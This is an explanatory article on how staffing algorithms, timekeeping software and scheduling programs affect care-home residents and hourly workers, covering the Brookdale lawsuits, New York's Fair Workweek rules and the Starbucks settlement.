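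During the pandemic, McNeal scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without Brookdale's approval. According to documents the Post saw, Brookdale dismissed her for it and criticised her handling of company resources. The company called her account inaccurate but wouldn't discuss confidential employment matters.

Former employees said that managers who scheduled more people than the program advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that repeat offenders could lose part of their bonus. Brookdale called this inaccurate too, without giving details. In a statement to Senior Housing News, a trade publication, it said that Service Alignment is a guide, that local leaders can adjust staffing to residents' needs, and that the program doesn't set staffing maximums.

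An internal email in a court record is hard to reconcile with that much freedom. Kelly Rubin, a senior director who oversaw the system, warned regional managers that it would probably show some homes needing more staff, but she wrote that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees. Rubin told the Post that she had expected increases because Brookdale already tended to staff its homes at a higher level than the roughly 500 it had just acquired. She said the email was meant to help managers evaluate the new figures. The cap came from a person, so the program itself may have set no maximum, but a home that needed three more full-time employees would still have gotten at most two.

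When a resident regularly took longer than the program allowed, Brookdale's caregivers were supposed to tell their manager, who would reassess the resident and might raise the fee. At one home in 2024, customers with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month for an average of about 14 more minutes of care a day, by the Post's calculation. That is roughly seven hours a month, at $67 to $100 an hour. Saralyn Kerrigan, who ran a home in Connecticut until 2014, said many employees found it hard to keep raising prices for people they looked after every day. This gave them a reason to hurry or skip tasks instead of reporting that the program allowed too little time.

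### What the harm can and can't be traced to

In 2016, a night-shift medication technician in Florida told the company's tip line that short staffing led colleagues to use wet wipes on residents instead of showering them. She also said they set the thermostat to 64°F (18°C) to keep residents in bed. This is one employee's account, but it describes how staff can stay within the time allowed by providing less care.

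The most serious case in the Post's report concerns Louise Walker, who was 89 and had dementia. She fell in her room at the Jacksonville home in April 2021, a few weeks after McNeal's dismissal, and died four days later. A police investigation found that staff had left her alone for two hours and 40 minutes, although the home's policy required a check at least every two hours. State investigators cited Brookdale for medical neglect because of poor supervision and a slow response.

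That official finding concerns Walker's care and doesn't establish that Service Alignment caused her death. The medication technician on duty had been allowed to go home early that night, so at least part of the shortage came from a decision made that day. Brookdale denies any wrongdoing. Its lawyers pointed out that the family's medical expert couldn't say a faster response would necessarily have saved her.

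The AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic Staffing Failures Linked to Resident Deaths at Leading Assisted-Living Chain Brookdale* makes the connection more firmly, but its only source is the Post's article. The article also describes a man who froze to death outside a Florida home in 2020, and says it's unclear whether the program played any role.

Timesheets from a lawsuit over homes in North Carolina offer broader evidence, though the two sides dispute what they show. The residents' expert compared seven homes' timesheets with the state's minimum staffing for 2016 to 2022. All seven fell short on at least 10% of shifts, and four did so on at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis missed employees such as cooks, who clock in under another department and help with care when they have time. Timesheets can't resolve this dispute if they record an employee's department but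 not the tasks she did.

### What the courts decided

Most of the lawsuits were proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Residents of Brookdale's California homes brought the longest-running one, *Stiner v. Brookdale*, in 2017. One of their experts compared the care time that residents of six homes needed each day with the staff time available. Another ran more than 1.3 million simulated tests of the same homes. Both concluded the homes were significantly understaffed. Brookdale objected that the first method did not account for caregivers combining tasks or helping several residents at once.

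In *Eidler et al v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al*, the federal judge, Gilliam (2023), admitted the experts' evidence but refused to let the residents sue over staffing as a class. The estimated shortages varied widely between homes, and Brookdale had produced evidence that local managers had discretion over staffing. He did not decide whether the homes had enough staff.

In a similar case against Sunrise Senior Living, however, an appeals court upheld the class in August 2023. Gordon and Vu (2023), in *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities*, explain that all of Sunrise's residents signed a standard agreement and were subject to the same staffing model, and that there was evidence that staff had little discretion to vary caregiver hours. Gordon and Vu, who wrote for an industry association, conclude that the ruling "effectively overruled" the Brookdale decision.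 But the further groups that Gilliam approved in 2024 did not revive the staffing class. They concerned access for people with disabilities, according to RBGG's *Stiner v. Brookdale*, a case history by the residents' lawyers.

The most direct accusation about the software came in a 2020 North Carolina complaint against Brookdale. According to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, the complaint accused the company of building flawed assumptions into the program to underestimate staffing and meet financial targets. It also claimed that managers needed permission from several layers of the company to change staffing levels. Brookdale called the complaint "completely without merit".

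In July 2025, news reports announced a settlement over Brookdale's staffing algorithm. The plaintiff, Patricia Templin, was a shareholder who had sued directors and executives on the company's behalf, claiming that they had harmed it through deliberate understaffing and misleading statements. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Summary Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2025) lists changes to corporate governance and $1.9 million in legal fees and expenses, but no compensation for residents and no change to Service Alignment. The defendants admitted no fault. *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees to settle* (Bonvissuto, 2025) reports that court documents did not specify the reforms.

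*Stiner* ended separately in a settlement that Gilliam approved in October 2025. The settlement mainly requires Brookdale to make three Californian homes accessible to disabled people (RBGG 2025). Two plaintiffs who still lived in Brookdale homes also obtained terms on staffing. For two years, Brookdale must report on staffing at those two homes to the residents' lawyers, and it must describe its staffing methods more clearly to residents there. Brookdale also promised to consider each building's physical layout and the manager's reasonable discretion when setting hours. The managers in Chicago and Denver had complained that such factors were left out, but the promise does not cover either city.

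Brookdale says in its report for the first quarter of 2026, *1Q26 10Q* (2026), that it is still defending itself against proposed class actions, including over staffing. It set aside $7.0 million in 2024 for this litigation and related claims. None of these rulings or settlements established that Service Alignment set staffing too low.

Competitors have also settled residents' claims without a ruling on their staffing. According to McKnight's Senior Living, Aegis Living settled two class actions for a combined $16.25 million in 2021, after residents claimed that it staffed homes to fit predetermined budgets instead of care needs. Another operator, Chancellor, faces a claim that it used a formula to bill residents for hours of care but not to set staffing. If that is true, improving the formula would make the bills more accurate without changing staffing.

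### When the record of hours is wrong

Staffing errors can remain disputed for years, but a failure of the whole payroll system is obvious at once. In December 2021, a ransomware attack disabled Kronos Private Cloud, a service that many employers used to record hours and prepare wages. Restoring its main functions took until late January 2022. In the meantime, some employers paid workers the same amount as in an earlier pay period, some paid for scheduled hours, and others recorded hours on paper or in spreadsheets. They then had to correct the differences between what they had paid and what workers were owed.

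If a company repeats an earlier week's pay during an outage, its total payroll can be roughly right even when individual workers are paid far too little or too much. A worker who earns $16 an hour and worked 30 hours in the earlier week would receive $480. If she worked 42 hours during the outage, she should receive $688, including time and a half for the two hours above 40, so she is $208 short. A colleague on the same wage who worked 18 hours after a 30-hour week is overpaid by $192 and may have to return it. The company's total payment to the two workers is only $16 too low.

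Paying scheduled hours handles a planned change better, but it leaves out extra time worked by anyone who stayed late or covered for a sick colleague. Paper records can include this time if staff fill them in during the week and keep a copy. Employees of several large companies, including PepsiCo and Tesla, sued over late or missing pay.

Timekeeping software can also record the wrong hours when it is working normally. *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance* (2017), by Elizabeth Tippett, Charlotte Alexander and Zev Eigen, examines the manuals and promotional material of timekeeping products and identifies rounding and automatic break deductions as features that can leave workers underpaid. Tippett's *How Employers Profit from Digital Wage Theft Under the FLSA* (2018) examines how employers can gain from these practices under federal wage law.

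Federal rules let employers round clock times to the nearest quarter of an hour if the rounding averages out over time, so that workers are paid for all the time they work. It may not average out if an employer punishes lateness, because staff may clock in early to be safe. Suppose they clock in up to seven minutes early, with every time in that range equally likely, and start work immediately. Rounding to the start of the shift then removes an average of 3.5 minutes of paid time per shift. Over five shifts, a worker loses an average of 17.5 minutes, or $4.67 at $16 an hour, even if rounding at the end of the shift is neutral.

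Rounding can also make a short break look like a full one. If Ana takes her break from 12.02 to 12.25, rounding to the nearest quarter-hour turns 23 minutes into 30. An auditor needs the original times to detect the shortage. In *Donohue v. AMN Services* (2021), California's Supreme Court barred employers from rounding meal break times.

Some timekeeping software automatically deducts a fixed break, often 30 minutes, from paid time, so workers don't have to clock out for lunch. The pay is right if they take the whole break. But a worker earning $16 an hour who works through a 30-minute break loses $8 unless someone cancels the deduction. The record looks the same as if the worker had taken the break, so only the worker and their colleagues may know about the error.

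It can be hard to show that such an error affects others. Buchalter's *Cole v. Universal Health Care* (2025) describes a nursing assistant who claimed that automatic break deductions at nursing homes had cost staff overtime pay. The employers said their policies were lawful and any problems were confined to particular sites, but a judge let part of the case go ahead as a collective claim. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports a case that year over unpaid lunch breaks, in which another nursing assistant failed at the same stage because she had only her own hearsay to show that colleagues were affected. Neither decision settled whether the employer owed money. A worker who could see the company's deduction settings would have much better evidence of a common cause than one with only her payslips.

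Unlike pay records that omit time and cost workers money, records of care can overstate staff time and hide a shortage of staff from families choosing a home. Courthouse News' *Brookdale Senior Living Center settles California case over inflated ratings* reports that California accused Brookdale of overstating how many hours nurses spent with residents to get better ratings, and that the company settled for $3.25 million. This case was separate from the disputes over Service Alignment.

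### Finding the error

Comparing allowed times with measured ones could have caught the problem with the showers near Fort Worth. Suppose showers there take 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 25 timed showers would then have a standard error of 2 minutes, so an eight-minute gap from the standard would be very unlikely to be chance. The home would have to time residents with dementia separately, since an average over all residents can hide a few long showers.

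A person with a stopwatch can miss the work that staff have dropped. If a caregiver uses a wet wipe but ticks "shower", the record will show a very quick shower and may make the standard look generous. Staff may also work differently while someone is timing them.

A log of skipped tasks covers part of this gap. A care home can compare each resident's plan with the help that staff gave, and a restaurant can count the customers who leave the queue, so that lost sales don't lower the next forecast. The log would have shown the missed showers in Florida, but only if caregivers could record them without risking a reprimand, because staff who are punished for entries soon stop making them.

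Overrides can reveal a wrong setting when many managers make the same change. Suppose managers regularly add staff at 40 of a chain's 50 homes with several buildings (80%), but at only 20 of its 200 single-building homes (10%). The difference strongly suggests that the program mishandles separate buildings. Each manager of a home with several buildings may think the problem is local, but headquarters could find the pattern by sorting the overrides by building type. Brookdale could have done this with the complaints from Denver and New Port Richey.

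This method fails when managers hide their changes or stop making them. McNeal's extra workers would look like trainees in a staffing record, so the record wouldn't show that the home needed more people. A chain that penalises managers for exceeding the program's figure therefore loses some of the information it needs to correct that figure.

Trying a new program at some sites first can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. A chain of care homes could introduce the program in 50 randomly chosen homes and leave 50 others unchanged for six months. If each home normally has two falls a month, the unchanged homes would record about 600. If the program raised falls by a fifth, the homes using it would record about 720. With independent falls, the difference between the groups would typically vary by about 36 by chance, so a gap of 120 would be hard to attribute to chance. Differences between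 homes would add variation, but the chain could reduce it by comparing each home with its own earlier record.

A chain would learn almost nothing about deaths from the same trial. If a fatal fall happens once in 20 years at a typical home, 50 homes would have about one in six months, too few for the chain to detect any plausible increase. It has to watch for earlier signs, such as late checks on residents, missed showers and falls without serious injury. It also has to decide beforehand what result would stop the rollout, or it may explain away a bad result.

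Pay settings are easier to test because the chain can recalculate past wages under a different rule. For example, it can recalculate a month's wages from the original clock times, without rounding, and compare the totals. If workers lose 15 minutes a week on average, the difference will be obvious across 10,000 people. If staff don't clock out for breaks, the test won't find the ones they worked through. To find those, the chain could ask workers at the end of each shift whether they took each break, and let them answer no without a manager's permission.

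None of this helps much if the results go to someone who can't act on them. A chain can make a named person responsible for each labour standard and pay rule, and send complaints about it directly to that person with a deadline for replying. Complaints should identify the suspected setting as well as the site, because "showers take 35 minutes, not 20" gives that person something to measure, while "Jacksonville needs more staff" leads to another assessment of the residents. In Chicago, measuring led to a correction, but the Post doesn't report whether Brookdale then checked other homes with small lifts.

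Outsiders can ask for company-wide figures too. In January 2024, the Senate Aging Committee (2024) asked large care-home operators for any internal staffing targets and the percentage of homes that met them. The companies answered some of its questions, but by April the committee had declined to publish the responses. The percentage would show how many homes fall short of their company's target, but not whether the target itself is too low for staff to give residents all their showers.

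### Repairing it

Changing a setting corrects the next payslip but not the earlier ones. To repay workers, the company must have kept the original clock times and the date the wrong setting took effect. It should also calculate what it owes without waiting for claims, because a worker who didn't notice that $4 was missing is unlikely to claim it.

Staffing errors are harder to correct, because missed care, such as a shower, can't be given retroactively. Gordon and Vu describe a court order, agreed to by a national assisted-living company and the opposing side, that ties future staffing to residents' assessments. The company must add up the minutes its software assigns to every resident's care. Over each two-week period, staff must work at least that total plus 20%, which covers tasks such as keeping records and talking to families. There are exceptions for care that residents refuse and for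 causes outside the company's control.

Under the order, if the software calculates that residents need 1,400 hours of care in two weeks, staff must work 1,680. This would stop a chain from assessing residents one way and staffing the home another way, but it wouldn't correct the software's task times. If every task took 28 minutes instead of the 20 allowed, care alone would need 1,960 hours, and the home could obey the order while 280 hours short. The home could also meet the two-week total with dangerously few staff on some nights if it had enough extra staff during the day.

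A second order that Gordon and Vu describe covers only what the company tells people. The company's contracts must state that assessments are one of several factors in staffing and that no resident is guaranteed a specific number of minutes. This gives families a more accurate description of what they are buying, but the company can comply without adding caregivers.

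## Writing scheduling law into the software

Each of the court orders on care-home staffing binds one company, but Fair Workweek laws bind every large employer in a trade. They govern when workers learn their schedules, what employers must pay for late changes, and how much rest workers get between shifts. Most of these rules consist of dates, hours and dollar amounts, so vendors sell software that they say can apply them. But some rules depend on who first suggested a change or whether a worker felt free to refuse, and software can't detect either.

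### What the laws require

San Francisco's law took effect in January 2015. Seattle, New York City and Emeryville, California, followed in 2017, Oregon in 2018, Philadelphia and Chicago in 2020, and Los Angeles in 2023. Euless, Texas, repealed its law in 2024. Members of Congress have proposed national rules, but none have passed, according to *Brewed for Trouble*, a commentary by the law firm Akerman.

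New York City's fast-food rules cover any chain with at least 30 restaurants nationwide, so a franchisee who owns only two of them must comply. Shops have separate, looser rules. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a 47-page guide, *Fair Workweek Law in Fast Food* (2023). The table shows the city's fast-food rules alongside those of the other places, which Lynn and colleagues compared.

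| Duty | New York City, fast food | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hours | A written regular schedule that stays the same from week to week | Usually a good-faith estimate when the job starts |
| Advance notice | 14 days | 14 days |
| Premium pay | $10 to $75 for each late change | Usually an hour's pay for added hours and half pay for lost ones |
| Rest between shifts | 11 hours, unless the worker consents in writing and gets $100 | 9 to 11 hours, where the law sets a limit |
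| Open hours | Current staff get the offer before the employer hires | Similar rules in many places |
| Records | Kept for three years | Kept for one to three years |

### From an estimate to a regular schedule

A good-faith estimate tells new workers roughly which days and hours to expect. Regulators found it hard to enforce because most laws didn't state how much the actual schedule could differ from it. One regulator told Lynn and colleagues that she "never knew what to do with" the estimates employers sent her, and another called the requirement "too slippery".

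New York replaced the estimate in July 2021. DCWP (2022) summarises the amendments, which introduced the regular schedule and restricted cuts of more than 15%. If a week's schedule differs from the regular one by more than 15%, the employer needs the worker's written consent before posting it. The calculation is

difference = hours that don't match the regular schedule / total hours in the regular schedule

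In one of DCWP's worked cases, Sam regularly works 22 hours a week, including Fridays from 6 am to 2 pm. His manager schedules him for 10 am to 3 pm one Friday. He starts four hours later than usual and finishes one hour later, so five hours, or 22.7% of his usual 22, don't match. A program that compared only the weekly totals would find a drop from 22 hours to 19, or 13.6%, and wrongly accept the schedule.

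Permanent cuts are also limited to 15%, unless the worker agrees or the employer has just cause or a genuine economic reason. The employer must generally measure the cut from the worker's highest regular total in the past 12 months. If Rebecca's hours go from 25 to 23 and later to 21 against her wishes, each cut is less than 9%, but the second is illegal because it leaves her 16% below 25. Software that compared her new hours only with her previous schedule would not detect the violation.

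### One late change, from click to payslip

Suppose the burger restaurant is in New York. At 4 pm on Friday, the manager hears about the football match and asks Ben, who is due to finish at five, to stay until seven. To pay him correctly, the restaurant and its software have to complete six steps:

1. The manager changes the end of Ben's shift on the screen. The program must keep the original schedule and the date Ben received it.
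2. The program compares the old and new times. If neither the start nor the end moves by more than 15 minutes, the restaurant needs no consent and owes no premium. A two-hour change requires both.
3. Ben can refuse without any penalty. If he agrees, he must do so in writing by 5.15 pm, and the program must record the date and time.
4. The program checks for exceptions. The restaurant would owe no premium if Ben had asked for the change, if he had traded shifts with a colleague, or if it already had to pay him overtime for the extra hours. None of these applies.
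5. The program looks up the premium, which is $15.
6. On payday, Ben receives $38 in wages for the two hours and the $15, which the restaurant must list separately with the date of the change.

In New York, Ben's consent makes the extra hours lawful but doesn't cancel the $15 premium. In Seattle, a worker's consent can exempt the employer from the premium if a manager has also had a one-on-one conversation with the worker. A program that applied Seattle's exemption everywhere would underpay workers in New York.

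The exceptions in the fourth step depend on facts that the program may not store. Suppose Ben had picked up an extra shift in the app. He would get a premium if the manager had posted the shift, but not if a colleague had dropped it, because that would be a trade. Ben taps the same button in both cases, so the program has to record where the shift came from.

The amount depends on the type of change and the notice given:

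| Notice before the first day of the weekly schedule | Hours added | Times moved, same hours | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 1 to 7 days | $15 | $15 | $45 |
| Less than 24 hours | $15 | $15 | $75 |

The notice period ends when the weekly schedule begins, even if the shift comes later in the week. If the schedule starts on Monday and the manager cancels Ben's Friday shift that Monday, Ben learns of it four days ahead, but the law treats this as less than 24 hours' notice, so the restaurant owes him $75. A program that counted the days to his shift would calculate $45. Even specialists can get this rule wrong, as Lynn and colleagues do when they count to the shift in their comparison of the laws.

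Some vendors describe New York's rules incorrectly on their websites. A Teambridge page marked as updated in April 2026 still lists the good-faith estimate, which is no longer required, and a $10 premium for changes made with at least 14 days' notice, for which the employer owes nothing. An undated Deputy help page also presents the estimate as a current duty. The vendors' software may still calculate the right amounts, but a manager who relied on these pages would get the law wrong.

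### What a late change does to the optimiser's arithmetic

Keeping Ben for the match costs $53 including the premium. In the earlier example, a fourth worker brought in $48 an hour in profit before wages, so two busy hours would bring in $96 and the restaurant would still gain. New York's law makes it slightly more expensive to add staff for a busy evening but much more expensive to send people home on a slow one.

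On the rainy Friday when the forecast fell, the manager could save $17 by sending the third counter worker home an hour early. In New York, the restaurant would then owe her a $75 premium. The restaurant can avoid the premium by paying her for the whole shift, but then it saves nothing. The table compares this with Seattle and Oregon, where the premium is at least half the pay for the lost hours.

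| Hours cut on the day | Wages saved at $17 an hour | Least the restaurant owes in New York | Least it owes in Seattle or Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | $17 | $8.50 |
| 4 | $68 | $68 | $34 |
| 8 | $136 | $75 | $68 |

New York's fixed premium removes any saving from cutting a shift by up to about four and a half hours. But cancelling an eight-hour shift still saves the restaurant $61, so the law deters small cuts more strongly than the ones that cost workers the most pay. Where the premium is half pay, the restaurant keeps half the saving however long the cut is.

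The $100 premium for a clopening works like the penalty in a schedule optimiser. Without it, the program gave Ana the Saturday opening after her Friday close because she cost $16 less than Ben. Once someone adds the premium to the program's costs, Ana costs $236 and Ben costs $152, so the program chooses Ben. If payroll adds it only after the schedule is final, the program still chooses Ana, and the restaurant pays $84 more than it would have paid for Ben.

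A clopening can also arise by accident. Ana was due to leave at 11 pm and return at 10 am the next day, but she stayed until 11.40 pm. In New York, the restaurant owes her $15 for staying late. If she agrees to start at 10 am anyway, it owes her another $100. If she instead starts 40 minutes later and loses that time, the second payment is $75. If her whole shift moves 40 minutes later, the second payment is $15.

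### What 38 interviews found

Lynn and colleagues studied how these rules pass from regulators to programmers, into workplaces and back to regulators. They interviewed eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers, for about an hour each. They also reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products. Of these, 32 advertised help with labour law and 23 mentioned specific Fair Workweek rules, but none explained how the software applied them.

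The study's four main findings concern how the software is written, how it is used at work, what evidence it gives regulators, and what problems it creates by itself.

Mistakes can enter the program before anyone uses it. Instructions pass from lawyers to operations staff to programmers, a process one defence lawyer compared to a game of telephone. A regulator said that vendors might take advice on a local scheduling law from a payroll accountant in another state. Vendors also have little reason to write special code for a few cities. Another regulator doubted that any vendor would do so if a place as small as Hoboken passed its own law. However, one lawyer thought a company had gained an advantage by adapting early.

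Managers can get around rules that the software applies correctly. In some systems, the manager selects the reason for a schedule change, and one regulator had seen managers choose whichever reason meant the worker got no premium. Another regulator reported that managers posted schedules that met the notice rule on paper but told staff not to count on them. One worker got a last-minute shift by going to his manager's office, although about 15 people had already applied for it through the software.

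Defence lawyers said that nobody will pull a worker off a busy counter to record on a screen that they agree to stay late. DCWP suggests asking at the start of the shift whether the worker would stay late if needed, and getting written consent then. This avoids interrupting service, but it relies on the manager expecting a busy evening.

Regulators who later ask for the data often get inconsistent records. Schedules may not match timesheets, names may be spelled differently, and the exemptions employers claim may conflict with their payroll. Many records also lack timestamps. Without a timestamp, a ticked box doesn't show whether Ben consented at 5.10 pm, which is lawful, or at the end of the week, which isn't. Some agencies employ data analysts, but newer ones often lack both the staff and the tools, so their cases can take longer or end in weaker settlements.

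An advocate complained that employers treat missing data as proof that nothing went wrong. New York's rules discourage this by requiring employers who can't produce the required records to show that they obeyed the law.

The software's design can also undermine the law. One vendor was building screens for workers who stayed more than 15 minutes late. They would first be asked to waive their premium pay, and could accept it on the next screen only if they refused. A regulator spotted this and told the vendor it was cheating. He also found consent screens written in dense legal language, so workers who read poorly would have to ask their manager which button to press.

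Software helped some people in the study. A defence lawyer believed he had obtained smaller settlements by showing that his clients had used electronic systems to try to comply. An advocate cited such software to answer employers who told lawmakers that compliance was impossible.

The study shows how compliance can fail but not how often, because the researchers found participants through their contacts, social media and visits to shops and restaurants, and several of the most striking examples come from the same regulator. Two of the lawyers they interviewed represented vendors, but they interviewed no vendors or developers, so nobody who designed the waiver screen had a chance to explain it. The interviews ended in August 2023, and some of the products have probably changed since.

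### Rules that resist code, and rules left vague on purpose

A 14-day deadline is easy to program, but the duty to offer open hours to current staff is much harder, because in New York it begins when an employer anticipates hiring someone. The employer must then post the shifts for three days and send them to current workers electronically. A program can detect when headquarters publishes a job advertisement, but not when a manager starts thinking about hiring. Hiring and scheduling are also often in different parts of the software, so one lawyer and the vendors he worked with were unsure where to put the rule.

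The weather exception has a similar problem. A restaurant owes no premium if it can't operate because severe weather threatens its employees' safety. If rain just keeps customers away and the manager asks for volunteers to go home, each volunteer gets $75. A program can get rainfall totals from a weather feed, but someone still has to judge whether the weather was dangerous.

The consent requirement is the hardest rule to put into code. In New York, consent counts only if the worker had a chance to refuse and felt no pressure from the employer. Software can ensure that workers are asked before their schedules change, and it can show the refuse button as clearly as the accept button, but it can't detect whether a worker agreed because they wanted the money or because the manager was standing next to them.

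Regulators can make some rules easier to program. New York's draft rules exempted small changes only if they added up to less than 15 minutes, so an employer that moved both ends of a shift by ten minutes would have owed a premium. The final rules test each end separately, which is simpler but protects workers slightly less. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, described the change in *Top 5 Surprises for NYC Fast Food Employers* (2022) and welcomed it because companies now only have to check start and finish times.

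Regulators keep other rules vague on purpose. Some told Lynn and colleagues that employers and vendors could use precise guidance to find loopholes. One preferred to answer questions privately by phone or email, and another withheld details to keep some discretion in enforcement. A third said her agency had not released its compliance guide because it didn't want to teach companies how to stay just within the law.

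The way an optimiser treats limits gives this worry some support. If a worker's regular schedule is 20 hours and the limit is 15%, the program can change three hours every week without the worker's consent. Unless the chain adds a penalty for changes below the limit, the program will make them whenever doing so saves money, so a precise limit can become the normal amount of change.

But a program needs some number, and if the regulator doesn't provide one, the vendor or the chain will. Vague rules also force employers who want to comply to guess. One defence lawyer worried that if a worker asked to leave early and was still paid for the full shift, the software might record the change as the employer's and add a premium. Under DCWP's guide for New York, an employer owes no premium if the worker asked for the change or if it pays for all the scheduled hours. Publishing worked cases seems better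 than leaving the rules vague, because programmers can then handle common situations correctly while the general ban on pressuring workers still covers the rest.

### Blocking an illegal schedule or warning about it

One manager in the study used software that displayed a hazard triangle when a worker had less than eight hours between shifts. She could still publish the schedule, and she sometimes overlooked the triangle because it was very small. She wanted the program to show "Error. Not possible" instead. The eight-hour threshold was also lower than the 9 to 11 hours required by laws that set a minimum, though the study doesn't name the city where she worked.

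If the burger restaurant's program flags two clopenings a week and the manager misses one warning in ten, about ten clopenings a year will go ahead without the worker's consent or the $100 premium. For each one, New York requires the employer to pay the worker the premium, plus $500 for failing to pay it and $500 for failing to get consent, so the restaurant could owe about $11,000 a year before any fines.

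Blocking can work quickly, as it did for on-call shifts at Gap, but that ban had no exceptions, while most Fair Workweek rules have some. A program that blocked every clopening would stop a worker in New York from taking the Saturday opening shift and the extra $100, even if she wanted them.

A manager whom the software blocks from entering a change may make it by text message instead. Many workers and managers in the study already arranged shifts through phone calls, group chats or paper. If blocking leads managers to make more changes outside the software, the worker may lose both the premium and the record that would prove she was owed it. Blocking also makes mistakes in the code harder to work around, because managers can't override them.

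The best solution for a clopening is to block it until the conditions are met. The program would request the worker's written consent and, once she gives it, add the $100 to her pay and let the manager publish the shift. For New York, it would have no waiver button. Warnings suit questions that need judgement. If Ben stays late every Friday, for example, the program could prompt the manager to consider changing his regular schedule.

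The reason for a late schedule change needs different treatment, because managers can pick one that avoids paying the worker a premium. One vendor tried having workers choose from a menu whether leaving early was their own idea or the manager's. According to the vendor's lawyer, regulators objected that requiring workers to give a reason was coercive. The program could instead assume that every late change came from the employer unless the worker had already sent a request through the app. The restaurant would sometimes pay a premium it didn't owe, but managers could no longer avoid one by selecting a different reason.

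### What the laws have achieved

Researchers have studied whether employers comply with these laws and whether schedules and workers' well-being improve. Lynn and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Kristen Harknett is the first author of three of the studies they cite. Daniel Schneider, who directs the Shift Project with her, co-wrote the interview study.

Mixed results are to be expected if many employers don't comply. Suppose a law halves late schedule changes at employers that follow it and has no effect at others. If half the workers have employers that comply, late changes fall by only a quarter overall, and a small survey could miss the effect. Researchers could not tell from such a result whether the rule itself was weak or the city had failed to enforce it.

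Managers at the clothing chain kept changing its four-week schedules, so advance notice alone may not be enough. A law that also charges employers for late changes should do better, provided that they pay. Kwon and Raman's concern that shops lose useful flexibility also applies, because a chain that can't adjust shifts cheaply might schedule fewer people from the start.

A drop in recorded schedule changes could mean that schedules have become steadier or that managers now make changes by phone. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the scheduling records with time clock data and with what workers report.

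### Starbucks, Chipotle and the part software played

Violations can be widespread years after a scheduling law takes effect. In New York's largest case, DCWP (2025) announced in December 2025 that Starbucks would pay $38.9 million to settle claims that it had broken the Fair Workweek Law more than 500,000 times since 2021. Over $35.5 million goes to more than 15,000 workers, and $3.4 million goes to civil penalties and costs. Chipotle agreed to a $20 million deal with the city in 2022, according to Restaurant Dive (2025).

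The Starbucks investigation began in 2022 with dozens of complaints about several cafés. After hearing from hundreds of employees and examining the company's data, DCWP extended it to the whole city. The agency found that most employees never got a regular schedule, that Starbucks routinely cut hours by more than 15%, and that the company hired new people while denying extra shifts to part-timers who wanted them.

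Most hourly employees receive $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024, so someone who worked for a year and a half receives $3,900. The law allows $200 for each violation of the regular-schedule rules in each week. Workers therefore receive at most a quarter of what they might have won, but they don't have to prove their individual cases.

Starbucks blames the law's complexity. Its *Navigating NYC’s Fair Workweek Law* (2025) gives the example of a worker who calls out for three hours. If the manager asks a colleague to cover, the company writes, this "could be considered a violation". DCWP's guide includes a nearly identical case, in which a worker, Maya, stays two hours late for a colleague who needs sick leave. The change is lawful if Maya consents in writing and gets $15. Starbucks is right that the employer must document even small changes like this one, but that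 doesn't explain why most of its workers had no regular schedule.

The city's announcement doesn't mention scheduling software, so it's unclear from the announcement whether software caused any of the violations. More than 300 cafés were involved, which suggests a shared policy or system more than careless managers. If Starbucks never created regular schedules, its software had nothing to compare a week's hours with, and even a correctly coded 15% check could not have worked. The software may have lacked the function, or Starbucks may not have used it.

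The company's later changes fit either explanation. Starbucks says it has since upgraded its tools with a feature called Automated Regular Scheduling, but it doesn't say what the earlier version could do. The settlement also requires it to keep detailed, machine-readable scheduling records, according to Akerman, which should make it easier for the city to find any future violations, whatever their cause.

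Smaller cases involve many of the same duties. At one Starbucks in Brooklyn, DCWP found that the company had failed to get workers' consent, pay premiums and offer hours to current staff first. Starbucks agreed to pay 48 workers more than $112,000. DCWP found the same three problems at all of Paris Baguette's New York bakeries. Software could have calculated the premiums and sent requests for consent, but the findings don't show whether the employers' programs had these features.

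Franchisees are liable too, even when they take the chain's advice about software. According to DCWP's *Fast Food Workers*, the city announced a settlement in March 2026 with Salz Management, which runs Dunkin' and Taco Bell restaurants. A regulator told Lynn and colleagues about a family-owned franchise that had asked its corporate office to recommend software to help it comply. The franchisee later called the regulator in tears because the business had never received so many violations.

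## Who answers for a decision the software made

The franchisee who called a regulator in tears had followed the corporate office's advice about software, but the violations were the franchisee's own. Being accountable for such a decision can mean having to explain it, having to repair the harm, or being punished for it. Three different parties can be accountable in these ways for a single bad shift.

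### One short-staffed Friday

Suppose a franchisee owns the burger restaurant and schedules its staff with a program the franchisor provides. The franchisor has set the labour standard at 1.6 minutes per customer, although serving one takes 2.0. A vendor supplies the forecast. The store manager heard on Wednesday that the school had moved its football match to Friday, but forgot to enter the change. The forecast for Friday is 80 customers between six and seven, but 100 come.

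The table shows how many counter workers the program would have assigned with each mistake corrected.

| Case | Customers | Minutes per customer | Total minutes, with 24 for fixed tasks | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 80 | 1.6 | 152 | 3 |
| Match entered | 100 | 1.6 | 184 | 4 |
| Standard corrected | 80 | 2.0 | 184 | 4 |
| Both corrected | 100 | 2.0 | 224 | 4 |

Correcting either mistake would have put a fourth worker on the counter, so the manager can truthfully say that the right standard would have prevented the shortage, and the franchisor can say that entering the match would have prevented it.

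That evening, Ana works through her half-hour break, and Ben burns his hand while rushing to empty a fryer. The next table gives each party's usual position in the United States.

| Party | What it can explain | What it must repair | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store manager | Why she didn't enter the match | Usually nothing out of her own pocket | A lost bonus, a warning or dismissal |
| Franchisee | Who approved the schedule, and which settings it could change | Ana's pay and, through insurance, Ben's injury | Fines |
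| Franchisor | Why the standard is 1.6 minutes | Usually nothing, unless it controlled the daily work | Bad publicity |
| Vendor | How the program arrived at 80 customers | Whatever its contract with its client requires | A lost client |

Nobody listed in the table can explain the whole shift. If Ana asks the manager why there were only three people at the counter, the manager will at best mention the match, because the manager may not know that the standard is wrong.

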